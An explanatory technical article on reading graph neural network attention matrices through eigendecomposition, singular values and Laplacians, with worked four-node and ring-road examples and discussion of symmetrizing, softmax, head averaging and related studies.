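# Reading a graph neural network through the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of its learned attention matrix

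## Graph neural networks, attention matrices and eigendecomposition

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of things (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. A highway system can also be a graph, with speed sensors as nodes and the stretches of road between them as edges. The network holds a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates it using the lists of other nodes. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys the use of graph neural networks in twelve fields, from drug discovery to climate modelling, and describes these models as the default wherever data have relational structure.

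Some of these networks also learn how strongly each node should influence each other node, which for N nodes gives an N by N table of weights. In *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2019) learned such a table for 207 speed sensors on the highways of Los Angeles County and inspected it by eye, column by column. It has 42,849 entries, too many to take in one at a time. A standard method in linear algebra breaks a table like this into patterns called eigenvectors, each with a number, its eigenvalue, that gives its strength. The question is whether a few of these patterns can summarize what the network has learned.

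### How one layer mixes nodes

Suppose each of the N nodes has F features, which for a traffic sensor might be its last F speed readings. These form a matrix H with one row per node and one column per feature. The N by N adjacency matrix A contains the given connections and does not change during training. Its entry A_ij is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. In a weighted graph, A_ij is instead the edge's weight, which might decrease with road distance.

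One layer of the network turns H into a new matrix H′:

H′ = f(M H W)

M is N by N and sits on the left, so it combines rows. The new row for node i is M_i1 times row 1, plus M_i2 times row 2, and so on, so M_ij is the weight of node j in the update of node i. W sits on the right and combines columns, in the same way for every node. The function f acts on each entry separately; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) organized more than 200 architectures around this split between "where information moves" and "what moves". A spectral reading of M covers only where information moves. If W multiplies some feature by zero, a large weight in M has no effect on that feature.

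In the simplest widely used design, M is fixed and only W is learned. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave every node an edge to itself and then divided each entry of the adjacency matrix by √(d_i d_j), where d_i is the number of edges at node i, including the new one. An edge between two nodes with many edges therefore gets a small weight, regardless of their features.

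### Where learned weights come from

A graph attention network computes the weights from the features instead. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, began with a score for each pair of nodes:

e_ij = LeakyReLU(aᵀ[W h_i ‖ W h_j])

Here h_i is the feature list of node i, written as a column, and the double bar joins two lists end to end. The vector a, like W, comes from training. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, 0.2 in this case. The network computes e_ij only where the graph has an edge between i and j, or where i and j are the same node, a restriction known as masking. A softmax then turns the scores in each row into weights:

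α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik), with k running over the neighbours of i and i itself

All these weights are positive and each row sums to one. For example, scores of 0, 2, −1 and −1 become weights of about 0.11, 0.81, 0.04 and 0.04, so a negative score becomes a small positive weight. The matrix of weights α_ij, called an attention matrix, replaces M in the layer equation. Because the weights depend on the features, a new input generally produces a new matrix.

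Masking leaves most of the attention matrix empty. The Cora citation dataset has 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links, so only about 13,600 of the matrix's 7.3 million possible entries are filled. Veličković and colleagues suggested that examining the attention weights might help people interpret the network, as it had in machine translation.

*How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2021) shows that the original graph attention network's scoring formula makes every node rank its possible neighbours in the same order. The vector a splits into two halves, one for each node, so the score before the LeakyReLU is p_i + s_j, a number for node i plus a number for node j. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so the ranking depends only on s_j, and nodes differ only in how sharp their preference is. The paper tests this with a lookup task in which each query node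 must find the one key node that matches it. The original network with a single set of scores could not fit even the training data, at any size of the task. GATv2, the paper's corrected version, applies W before the LeakyReLU and a after it, and reached 100% on both training and test data with up to 100 keys. A column with large weights in every row of an attention matrix may therefore reflect the scoring formula as much as the data.

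Most networks run several copies of this mechanism in parallel. Each copy, called an attention head, has its own a and W and therefore its own matrix. The layer concatenates the heads' outputs or, in the last layer, averages them. In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) counted one N by N matrix per head per layer each time the model runs. Referring to "the" learned matrix of a network therefore means picking one of these. The paper also covers graph transformers, which can drop the mask so that any node can put weight on any other.

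A network can instead skip the scores and train the entries of M directly as ordinary parameters, which gives an interaction matrix that is the same for every input. One reason to do this is that the given graph may be unreliable. In a recommendation system, Wu and colleagues note, two linked users may have quite different tastes, and two users with the same taste may have no link. Reweighting the existing edges can fix the first problem but not the second. Their own design trains M indirectly, through two narrow tables E₁ and E₂, each with N rows and c columns. It sets M = softmax(ReLU(E₁E₂ᵀ)), which takes 2Nc trained numbers instead of N². *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025) covers networks with a trainable weighted adjacency matrix for spreadsheet-like data, where the nodes are the columns of the spreadsheet. The most direct published use of the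 spectral method, *Beyond Attention* (Alisetti, Kalagi and Krishnagopal, 2025), also has a matrix of this kind in its traffic model, InterGAT.

An attention matrix that is trained directly only covers the nodes it was trained on, so a matrix for 207 sensors has no row for a 208th. By contrast, a graph attention network can run on graphs that were not in its training data, because it learns a rule for computing the weights rather than the weights themselves. The fixed set of nodes does make interpretation easier, because there is only one matrix per head to explain.

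### Eigenvectors and a four-node example

Take a vector x with one number per node and multiply it by M. The result is usually a different pattern across the nodes. For a few special patterns, though, M changes only the scale:

M v = λ v

A non-zero vector v with this property is an eigenvector, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. The set of all eigenvalues is the spectrum of M.

Matters are simplest when M is symmetric, with M_ij = M_ji. There are then N eigenvectors of length one, all at right angles to each other, with real eigenvalues, and together they rebuild the matrix exactly:

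M = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + … + λ_N v_N v_Nᵀ

Each v_k v_kᵀ is an N by N matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th entries of v_k. The full sum contains everything in the original matrix, so writing it out doesn't reduce the amount to read. Summarizing the matrix requires dropping terms, and the summary is good only if the remaining terms account for most of the matrix.

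A small invented matrix makes this concrete. Four nodes form two pairs, {1,2} and {3,4}; they could be two sensors on each of two roads. The weight is +2 within a pair, −1 across pairs, and 0 from a node to itself:

```
        1    2    3    4
  1     0    2   -1   -1
  2     2    0   -1   -1
  3    -1   -1    0    2
  4    -1   -1    2    0
```

Try the vector (1, 1, −1, −1). Row 1 gives 0·1 + 2·1 + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 4. Row 2 gives 4 as well, and rows 3 and 4 give −4. The output is four times the input, so this is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. The others take no longer to check:

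| Eigenvector v | M v | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (4, 4, −4, −4) | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | (−2, 2, 0, 0) | −2 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, −2, 2) | −2 |

The table uses whole numbers for legibility; dividing each vector by its length gives the v_k in the formula. Two eigenvectors share the eigenvalue −2, so any nonzero linear combination of them, such as (1, −1, 1, −1), is also an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. The sign of each eigenvector is also arbitrary, since v and −v are equivalent. Software has to return one of these options, but which one it returns has no meaning.

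Suppose each node has one feature, its speed, with values 50, 60, 20 and 30, and that W and f leave their inputs unchanged. The layer's output for node 1 is 2·60 − 20 − 30 = 70, and the whole output is (70, 50, −50, −70). The eigenvectors give the same result. The input is 40 times (1, 1, 1, 1), the overall average, plus 15 times (1, 1, −1, −1), the contrast between the roads, minus 5 times each of the two within-pair differences. M multiplies these parts by 0, 4, −2 and −2, so the average disappears, the contrast between roads grows from 15 to 60, and the within-pair differences double and change sign. Their sum is again (70, 50, −50, −70). The same four eigenvalues and eigenvectors determine what M does to any input.

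### Singular values, rank and the Laplacian

Many learned matrices are not symmetric, often for good reason. For example, congestion on one road slows traffic on the roads that feed into it, but the reverse need not hold. *Spectral Adaptive Graph Transformer for Efficient and Scalable Traffic Forecasting* (Ghaffari, Pirttikangas and Gilman, 2026) therefore uses a learned node-mixing matrix that is directed and also depends on the current state of traffic. Without symmetry, eigenvalues may be complex, eigenvectors may not be at right angles, and there may be too few eigenvectors to rebuild the matrix.

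The singular value decomposition works for every matrix. It pairs an input pattern w_k with an output pattern u_k, both of length one:

M w_k = σ_k u_k, and M = σ₁u₁w₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂w₂ᵀ + … + σ_N u_N w_Nᵀ

The input patterns are at right angles to each other, and so are the output patterns. The singular value σ_k is the factor by which M stretches the input pattern, and it is never negative. Singular values can differ from eigenvalues even with two nodes. If node 2 influences node 1 with weight 1 and every other weight is zero, both eigenvalues are 0, just as they would be for a matrix of zeros. The singular values are 1 and 0, and the 1 reflects node 2's influence on node 1. For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, so the four-node matrix has singular values 4, 2, 2 and 0.

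The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, which is also the smallest number of terms u wᵀ that sum to it. The four-node matrix has rank 3. The original graph attention network uses scores of the form p_i + s_j. Without a mask, the matrix of these scores has rank at most 2 for any number of nodes, because it is the sum of a matrix with constant rows and a matrix with constant columns. The LeakyReLU, mask and softmax applied afterwards can each raise the rank.

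Spectral work on fixed graphs mostly decomposes another matrix, the graph Laplacian:

L = D − A

D has the row sums of A on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a symmetric A and any vector x,

xᵀL x = ½ Σ_ij A_ij (x_i − x_j)²

which is small when neighbours have similar values and large when they differ. With non-negative weights no eigenvalue of L can be negative, and eigenvectors with small eigenvalues vary smoothly over the graph. Kipf and Welling derived their layer from a normalized version, I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), whose eigenvectors serve as the frequencies of a graph much as sine waves do for sound.

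If the only roads run between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4, the Laplacian of that road graph has eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each disconnected piece. When the learned matrix M replaces A, D is zero because every row of M sums to zero. L is then −M, and its eigenvalues are −4, 0, 2 and 2, where the −4 comes from the negative weights.

### Recovering the two groups

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, (1, 1, −1, −1), is positive on nodes 1 and 2 and negative on nodes 3 and 4, so its signs identify the two pairs. The pairs are also visible in the four by four table, but only because the nodes in each pair are listed next to each other. If 207 sensors were shuffled, the blocks would no longer be visible in the table, but each sensor would keep the same entry in the eigenvector.

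On its own, this first term gives +1 within each pair and on the diagonal, and −1 across pairs. The two terms with eigenvalue −2 then raise the within-pair weights to 2 and lower the diagonal to 0. The squared entries of the matrix sum to 24, and the first term accounts for 16 of that.

Splitting nodes by the signs of an eigenvector is an established technique in network science. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, applied it to a matrix with entries

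B_ij = A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m

where k_i is the number of edges at node i and m is the number of edges in the graph. The subtracted part is the number of edges to expect between i and j if someone placed them at random. Like the four-node matrix, B is symmetric, mixes positive and negative entries, and has rows that sum to zero, so (1, 1, …, 1) is always an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. For four people with friendships only between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4, B has exactly the eigenvectors in the table above, with eigenvalues 1, 0, −1 and −1. Newman also used the sizes of the entries, since a node with an entry near zero sits on the border between groups. On a well-known record of friendships in a karate club that later broke apart over a dispute, the signs matched the two factions exactly, and the largest entries belonged to the ringleaders.

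A split can be written as a vector s, with +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The value of sᵀB s is high when edges fall within groups more often than expected by chance. The leading eigenvector points towards splits with a high value, which is why its signs can be used to find the groups. In general this is an approximation, because the entries of s must be +1 or −1 and those of an eigenvector need not be. The result is exact in the four-node example, where sᵀM s is 16 for the split into {1,2} and {3,4} and at most 0 for every other split.

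The algebra holds for any symmetric matrix, including a learned one, but the interpretation is harder to carry over. Each entry of Newman's matrix is defined as a surplus or shortage of observed edges, so a group in its eigenvector is a group of people with unusually many friendships among themselves. The entries of a learned matrix are weights produced by training the network to reduce its prediction error. Two sensors can therefore have the same sign in an eigenvector because they share a road, or because one is useful for predicting the other.

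## Choosing the matrix to decompose

Picking one head, layer and input still leaves a choice of matrix. Softmax turns the matrix of scores into a different one, and researchers also average matrices or multiply them together. The results have different spectra, even in the four-node example:

| Matrix | Question | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before softmax | Which pairs did training score high or low? | 4, 0, −2, −2 |
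| Weights after softmax | What does one head do to the node features? | 1, 0.839, −0.700, −0.700 |
| Weights after softmax, averaged with the identity matrix | What does the layer do if each node also keeps its old features? | 1, 0.919, 0.150, 0.150 |
| Average of two heads that pair the nodes differently | Which weights do the heads have in common? | 1, 0.069, 0.069, −0.700 |
| Product of two identical layers | How much of each node's input reaches each node's final output? | 1, 0.703, 0.490, 0.490 |

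### Before and after softmax

The raw matrix contains the learned weights before softmax or any other normalization. The applied matrix multiplies the node features. Without normalization, the two are the same, and the applied weights can be negative.

Row 1 of the four-node matrix contains the scores from the earlier softmax example, 0, 2, −1 and −1, which become weights of 0.110, 0.810, 0.040 and 0.040. The other rows contain the same scores in a different order, so the applied matrix is:

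```
          1       2       3       4
  1     0.110   0.810   0.040   0.040
  2     0.810   0.110   0.040   0.040
  3     0.040   0.040   0.110   0.810
  4     0.040   0.040   0.810   0.110
```

In this case the eigenvectors stay the same and only the eigenvalues change. The eigenvalue of the constant vector (1, 1, 1, 1) rises from 0 to 1, becoming the largest. The eigenvalue for the contrast between the pairs, (1, 1, −1, −1), falls from 4 to 0.839, and those for the two within-pair differences go from −2 to −0.700. With speeds of 50, 60, 20 and 30, the applied matrix outputs about (56, 49, 31, 24), while the raw matrix gives (70, 50, −50, −70). The applied matrix keeps the average speed, which the raw matrix removes, and slightly shrinks the contrast between the roads.

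The constant vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 of every row-stochastic matrix, which has non-negative entries and rows that sum to one. If every node has the value 1, each output is a weighted average of ones, which is 1. No eigenvalue can exceed 1 in absolute value, because averaging cannot increase the largest absolute value. Softmax makes the attention matrix row-stochastic even in an untrained network, so this top eigenvalue is not evidence of learning. Newman found groups from the signs of an eigenvector. Doing the same here requires the second eigenvector, because the entries of the constant vector all have the same sign.

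Softmax also changes what individual entries mean. The score of 0 from a node to itself has become a weight of 0.110, nearly three times the weight across pairs. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores in the same row, so a raw score of zero does not mean no influence, and a weight of exactly zero requires a mask.

For the same reason, part of the raw spectrum is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every entry of the raw four-node matrix moves the eigenvalue of the constant vector from 0 to 20, making it the largest by far, but the applied matrix and the network's predictions do not change. Subtracting each row's mean before decomposing a raw matrix removes this ambiguity. The original four-node matrix needs no correction because its rows already sum to zero.

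The overall size of the scores also matters. Doubling them doubles every raw eigenvalue but moves the applied ones to 1, 0.990, −0.959 and −0.959. *Graph Convolutional Attention* (Khalafi, Rozada and colleagues, 2026) derives the limit as the scores grow for a matrix with ones inside blocks of nodes and zeros elsewhere. In that limit, softmax spreads each node's weight evenly over its block, so the matrix keeps patterns that are constant within blocks and removes all others. For blocks of three and two nodes, the raw eigenvalues are 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0, while the limiting ones are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the block sizes can no longer be read from the eigenvalues.

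Their paper studies how to recover a clean graph from a noisy copy. In its analysis, the raw scores correct the noisy graph's eigenvalues, and softmax then reduces the error in its eigenvectors. The softmax result assumes small noise, equal blocks and eigenvalues that are already correct.

The applied matrix is therefore the right one to decompose when describing what a layer does to its input. The raw matrix is still useful for finding pairs with low scores, which softmax turns into small positive weights. Readers need to know which matrix a paper used, but this can be unclear. For example, Alisetti and colleagues call the matrix they decompose both a "learned interaction matrix" and a "learned attention matrix".

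Some designs have more than two candidates. *CoulGAT* (Gokden, 2019) describes a graph attention network for molecules that starts from a fixed matrix of inverse squared distances between atoms. Each layer raises every entry of this matrix to its own trained power, and these powers form an interaction matrix, P, which is the same for every molecule. A softmax over the result gives a row-stochastic matrix that mixes the atoms' features once. The layer uses the mixed features to compute a second row-stochastic matrix, and only this one multiplies the features in the layer's output. Gokden interpreted P, which shows how training changed the effect of distance but not the final attention weights between atoms.

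The fixed matrix was symmetric, since the distance between two atoms is the same in both directions. P came out asymmetric, and nothing in the training ties P_ij to P_ji. This asymmetry does not show that the network learned a directed relation, because Gokden initialized P with random numbers, so it was already asymmetric before training. For molecules of up to 29 atoms, the usual formula for this initialization gives the entries a standard deviation of about 0.37 on the scale that Gokden plots. After training it was 0.456, so much of the asymmetry could be left over from initialization. In one of the paper's simpler models, leaving out the trained powers lowered the validation error from 0.237 to 0.222.

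### Three ways to handle asymmetry

Softmax usually makes a matrix asymmetric even if the scores are symmetric, because it divides each row by a different total. The four-node matrix is an exception because all its rows contain the same scores and so have the same total. If the score between nodes 1 and 2 rises from 2 to 3 in both directions, the exponentials in rows 1 and 2 each sum to 21.8, while those in rows 3 and 4 still sum to 9.1. Node 3 then has a weight of 0.017 in the update of node 1, and node 1 has a weight of 0.040 in the update of node 3. The group eigenvector becomes about (1, 1, −2.39, −2.39). Its signs still identify the pairs, but it is no longer orthogonal to the constant vector.

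The eigenvalues stay real in this case, as they do whenever the raw scores are symmetric. Complex eigenvalues can appear when the scores themselves depend on direction, which is normal in attention networks. A simple case is a ring road with four sensors, where each sensor takes its new value from the one upstream:

```
        1    2    3    4
  1     0    0    0    1
  2     1    0    0    0
  3     0    1    0    0
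  4     0    0    1    0
```

The eigenvalues are 1, i, −1 and −i, where i is the square root of −1. The imaginary ones reflect rotation, because each application of the matrix moves every value one sensor along, and four applications return every value to its starting sensor. There are three common ways to deal with a matrix like this.

The singular value decomposition works for any matrix and avoids complex numbers. However, all four singular values of the ring are 1, as they would be if every sensor kept its own value, so the singular values alone cannot distinguish a ring from four unconnected sensors. The input and output patterns also differ, which makes it harder to follow the effect of applying a matrix repeatedly.

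The top singular value also has a different meaning from the top eigenvalue. Zhu and Razavian (2019), in *Variationally Regularized Graph-based Representation Learning for Electronic Health Records*, proved that the top singular value is at least 1 if every row sums to 1. It exceeds 1 when some nodes receive more total weight than others. For example, if every node in a four-node graph puts its whole weight on node 1, the top eigenvalue is 1 but the top singular value is 2.

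Symmetrizing replaces M with ½(M + Mᵀ), where Mᵀ is the transpose, M with its rows and columns swapped. This guarantees real eigenvalues and eigenvectors at right angles. If the entries are non-negative, it also gives a Laplacian without negative eigenvalues. For the ring, the result has a weight of ½ between neighbouring sensors and eigenvalues of 1, 0, 0 and −1. If traffic ran the other way, with each sensor copying the next one, the symmetrized matrix would be the same. A reader can tell from it that sensors 1 and 2 are connected, but not which influences the other. Symmetrizing can also change the row sums. If all four nodes put their whole weight on node 1, the symmetrized rows sum to 2.5 for node 1 and 0.5 for the others, so multiplying by the new matrix no longer takes weighted averages.

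The third option is to keep M as it is and use both its right and left eigenvectors. The right eigenvectors are the ordinary ones, which satisfy M v = λ v, and the left eigenvectors satisfy uᵀM = λuᵀ. Both sets have the same eigenvalues but generally contain different vectors. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) interprets a row-stochastic attention matrix as a random walk that moves from node i to node j with probability M_ij. The left eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, scaled to sum to one, gives the long-run share of time the walk spends at each node. Google's PageRank ranks web pages by the same principle.

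In the four-node example with the higher score, this left eigenvector is about (0.353, 0.353, 0.147, 0.147). If we applied the layer repeatedly, all nodes would approach the same value, an average of the four starting values weighted by these numbers. The right eigenvector for the same eigenvalue is constant, so it doesn't show these weights.

Left and right eigenvectors keep the direction, but the decomposition can still have complex numbers or missing eigenvectors. When the eigenvectors aren't at right angles, the terms overlap, so their sizes no longer add up to the size of the matrix in a simple way. The long-run shares may not be unique if the graph has disconnected pieces, and on the ring the walk never settles. Erel and colleagues solve both of these problems as PageRank does, by adding a small probability of jumping to any node.

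*Multi-hop Attention Graph Neural Network* (2020) takes this third approach and writes the attention matrix as VΛV⁻¹, with the right eigenvectors as the columns of V. It states that the eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, but the eigenvalues of a matrix like the ring can be complex, and only their absolute values are guaranteed to be at most 1.

### Symmetrized attention in language models

Several studies of language models symmetrize attention before decomposing it, with tokens (words or pieces of words) as the nodes. In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël (2026) averaged each post-softmax attention matrix with its transpose, combined the heads of each layer and decomposed the Laplacian of the result. A threshold on one spectral measure separated valid from invalid mathematical proofs with 83 to 86% accuracy across seven models, with the measure, layer and threshold selected on separate data. *Spectral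 Archaeology* (Noël, 2026) used the same construction on 12 models. In one of them, the second-smallest Laplacian eigenvalue, which measures how well connected the tokens are, fell from about 0.90 to as low as 0.08 when English sentences changed from active to passive voice.

In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave language models sequences of numbers. With enough context, chaotic sequences produced attention graphs with weaker connectivity than periodic sequences did. So the spectrum of a symmetrized attention matrix can be informative, but Bao and colleagues leave the direction of attention to future work.

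*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) proves that any measure computed from the singular values of M, or from the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, is the same for M and Mᵀ. Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(M + Mᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, ½(M − Mᵀ), and transposing M changes only the sign of the antisymmetric part. Because transposing M reverses every influence, these measures cannot distinguish a set of influences from its reverse. The paper calls this orientation blindness. It applies to several published methods for detecting false statements by language models, including LapEigvals and the part of LLM-Check that uses attention.

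M and Mᵀ have the same eigenvalues, so these can't show which nodes influence which. That information is in the vectors. Transposing M swaps the input and output patterns of its singular value decomposition, so an analyst who keeps both sets and knows which is which can still recover the direction of influence.

Dahlem and colleagues also define an asymmetry coefficient, G, as the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the antisymmetric part divided by that of M. G is about 0.02 for the four-node example with the higher score and 0.71 for the ring. Computing G before symmetrizing a matrix shows how much of it would be lost.

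It is less clear how much the lost direction matters in practice. Dahlem and colleagues tested how well their measures separate false answers from correct ones, after correcting for answer length. A measure's score is the fraction of the time it ranks an answer of one kind above an answer of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Measures that ignore direction scored between 0.62 and 0.84. Measures based on G mostly scored between 0.53 and 0.63, and adding G to the other measures significantly improved the score in only 5 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. But G is the same for M and Mᵀ, so these experiments test the value of knowing how asymmetric attention is, not the value of knowing its direction.

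Symmetrizing also loses less information in these language models than in most graph networks. Each token can put weight only on itself and earlier tokens, so every entry of M above the diagonal is zero. Anyone who knows the order of the tokens can recover M from the symmetrized matrix by doubling the entries below the diagonal and setting those above it to zero. Road sensors generally have no such order, so symmetrizing their matrix loses the direction of attention between them. Symmetrizing is also useful in the language models because the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so the eigenvalues of M would only show how much weight each token gives itself.

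*Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (2025) repeats its analysis with two directed Laplacians to check that symmetrizing is not responsible for its results. The first again averages a matrix with its transpose before the eigenvalue is computed. The second, a magnetic Laplacian, records direction as an angle in the complex numbers but still has real eigenvalues. Reversing all the connections changes the sign of the angles but not the eigenvalues. The check is evidence that the results do not depend on one particular way of symmetrizing, but it cannot show whether direction matters, because M and Mᵀ give the same eigenvalues under both Laplacians.

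### Combining heads, inputs and layers

A network with three layers of eight heads has 24 learned matrices. Averaging the heads in each layer reduces these to three, but it can hide groupings that are clear in individual heads. Suppose one head has the applied four-node matrix, and a second has the same weights but pairs node 1 with 3 and node 2 with 4. Each head's grouping has an eigenvalue of 0.839. In the average matrix, node 1 gives a weight of 0.425 to each of nodes 2 and 3, and the eigenvalue of each grouping drops to 0.069, so both groupings almost vanish. Averaging can also remove direction. If one head copies values clockwise around the ring and another copies them anticlockwise, their average is exactly the symmetrized matrix.

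Erel and colleagues interpret an average over heads as a random walk that picks a head at random before each step. They consider averaging reasonable if the heads are similar. They propose giving more weight to heads with a large second eigenvalue, because a walk in such a head tends to stay within clusters of nodes for longer. In their image experiments, these heads were more useful for dividing a picture into its parts.

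The average of the heads' attention matrices is usually not a matrix the network applies, because most layers concatenate the outputs of their heads. Even when a layer averages the outputs, the result is the same as applying the average matrix only if all heads share the same W, which they normally do not. The average is more useful for finding a layer to examine than for explaining that layer. In *Spectral Archaeology*, the drop in connectivity appeared in the combined matrix, but identifying the heads responsible took a separate experiment. With ten heads of the second layer removed, connectivity was 0.15 when a gradient calculation had selected the heads and 0.20 when they were chosen at random.

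Averaging over inputs raises the same problem, since the two groupings could also come from two inputs to one head. In the example, averaging the matrices gives 0.069, while averaging their eigenvalues gives 0.839. The average eigenvalue correctly shows that each input has a strong grouping, but not that the groupings differ. An interaction matrix avoids the problem because it is the same for every input.

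Sometimes there is no common matrix to average. Zhu and Razavian represented each patient as a graph of that patient's recorded diagnoses and laboratory results, so the nodes differed between patients. They decomposed a separate attention matrix for each patient and compared the distributions of singular values, which showed variation that an analysis of one patient would have missed. In their basic model, more than half of the patients they analysed had only one singular value that was not close to zero. After they added a penalty that kept the node features from bunching together, every patient had at least two, and most had at least five.

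Khalafi and colleagues found a related limitation in the networks themselves. In their setting, standard raw scores cannot adapt to the eigenvalues of the input graph, so training fits them to an average over all the training graphs. The extra error equals a measure of how much the graphs' spectra vary. Across five datasets, the improvement from scores that do adapt correlated with an estimate of this variation (0.81).

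Multiplying the matrices of successive layers estimates how much of each node's original input reaches each node's final output. The estimate is exact only if W and f leave their inputs unchanged. If two layers both have the applied four-node matrix, the product's eigenvalues are the squares of that matrix's eigenvalues (1, 0.703, 0.490 and 0.490), so the negative ones become positive. Node 1 gives 0.810 of its weight to node 2 in each layer, but over both layers it gives 0.671 to itself and only 0.181 to node 2, because most of what it receives from node 2 in the second layer came from node 1 in the first. When the layers differ, the eigenvalues of the product are generally not the products of the layers' eigenvalues, and the product of two symmetric matrices is usually asymmetric.

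Many networks also have skip connections, which add a node's old features to its new ones. Analysts often include them by replacing M with ½(I + M), where I is the identity matrix. Erel and colleagues show that this leaves the long-run shares of the random walk unchanged. The replacement changes each eigenvalue λ to (1 + λ)/2, so −0.700 becomes 0.150. The four-node network therefore has negative eigenvalues only if the analyst leaves the skip connection out of the matrix.

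Even a single layer may apply a matrix other than its attention matrix. The layer in *Multi-hop Attention Graph Neural Network* applies a weighted sum of all powers of M, so that nodes several steps apart can influence each other directly. The sum has the same eigenvectors as M, but each eigenvalue λ becomes α/(1 − (1 − α)λ), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weights shrink with distance. With α at 0.15, the eigenvalues in the four-node example become 1, 0.523, 0.094 and 0.094.

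## What the eigenvalues and their signs mean

### Amplification and reversal

As the four-node example showed, a layer multiplies the part of its input that lies along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. That part grows if the eigenvalue's absolute value is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. A negative eigenvalue also flips the part's sign, which is why sensor 2 starts out faster than sensor 1 in that example but ends up slower.

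If m layers in a row use the same matrix, they multiply each pattern by λ^m, so small differences between eigenvalues compound. Three passes through the raw matrix multiply the contrast between the roads by 64 and the within-pair differences by −8. After softmax the eigenvalues are 0.839 and −0.700, so ten passes leave 17% of the contrast and 3% of the within-pair differences, while the average speed stays the same. Repeated averaging of this kind is one reason deep graph networks often end up with nearly identical features at every node, a problem called oversmoothing.

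When M is asymmetric, an eigenvalue describes only how M scales the corresponding eigenvector. Other inputs can grow by a larger factor, up to the largest singular value.

### Negative entries and negative eigenvalues

A negative entry M_ij means that the layer subtracts a multiple of node j's value when it updates node i, while a negative eigenvalue means that the matrix reverses the sign of some pattern of node values. Either can occur without the other. If two nodes swap values, the matrix contains only zeros and ones, but its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The applied four-node matrix has only positive entries and two eigenvalues of −0.700. A matrix with 1 within each pair and on the diagonal and −1 across pairs has eight negative entries, but its eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0.

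Negative eigenvalues often come from the diagonal. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so a symmetric matrix with zeros on the diagonal must have negative eigenvalues unless all its entries are zero. In the raw four-node matrix, the two eigenvalues of −2 offset the 4. If every node also gave itself a weight of 2, all four eigenvalues would rise by 2, to 6, 2, 0 and 0. Nothing would then be reversed, even though the weights between nodes would be unchanged. The −2 arises because each sensor takes on its partner's value and keeps none of its own, not because the two sensors conflict.

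### The sign of M depends on W

In the layer equation, M appears only together with W, and

M H W = (−M) H (−W)

Changing the sign of both M and W leaves the output the same, as does multiplying M by 10 and dividing W by 10. If training adjusts M and W freely, two runs can reach the same predictions with eigenvalues of opposite sign. Reversing the sign of the raw four-node matrix gives eigenvalues of −4, 0, 2 and 2, so the largest now belongs to the within-pair differences instead of the contrast between the roads. Sorting eigenvalues by absolute value avoids this problem. Reversing the sign doesn't change the eigenvectors or the ratios between eigenvalues.

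Softmax removes the ambiguity from M, because a row-stochastic matrix stops being row-stochastic when its sign or scale changes. The layer as a whole can still reverse patterns, though, since W may have negative eigenvalues of its own. Take an input with pattern v across the nodes and pattern z across the features. If M v = λ v, and W is symmetric with W z = μ z, then

M (v zᵀ) W = λμ (v zᵀ)

The layer multiplies this part of the input by λμ. N nodes and F features give N × F such products, so the same eigenvalue of M can amplify a pattern in one feature and reverse it in another.

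### Attraction and repulsion

Di Giovanni, Rowbottom and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding convolution on graphs via energies*, worked out what this means for neighbouring nodes. They studied networks that add the output of each layer to its input:

H′ = H + τ A H W

where τ is a step size and A is the normalized adjacency matrix. Each layer multiplies a pattern by 1 + τλμ, where λ is now an eigenvalue of A. The same algebra holds if a symmetric learned matrix M replaces A, provided every layer uses the same one. For the raw four-node matrix, with τ = 1 and a single feature, W is just a number μ:

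| Pattern | Eigenvalue of M | Factor if μ = 0.1 | Factor if μ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contrast between the roads | 4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Difference within a pair | −2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

With μ at 0.1, the speeds of 50, 60, 20 and 30 become 57, 65, 15 and 23. The gap between sensors on the same road, which have a positive weight between them, shrinks from 10 to 8, and the gap between the two roads' average speeds grows from 30 to 42. With μ at −0.1, the speeds become 43, 55, 25 and 37, so the gap within each road grows to 12 and the gap between the roads shrinks to 18. A negative eigenvalue of W has the same effect as reversing the sign of every edge.

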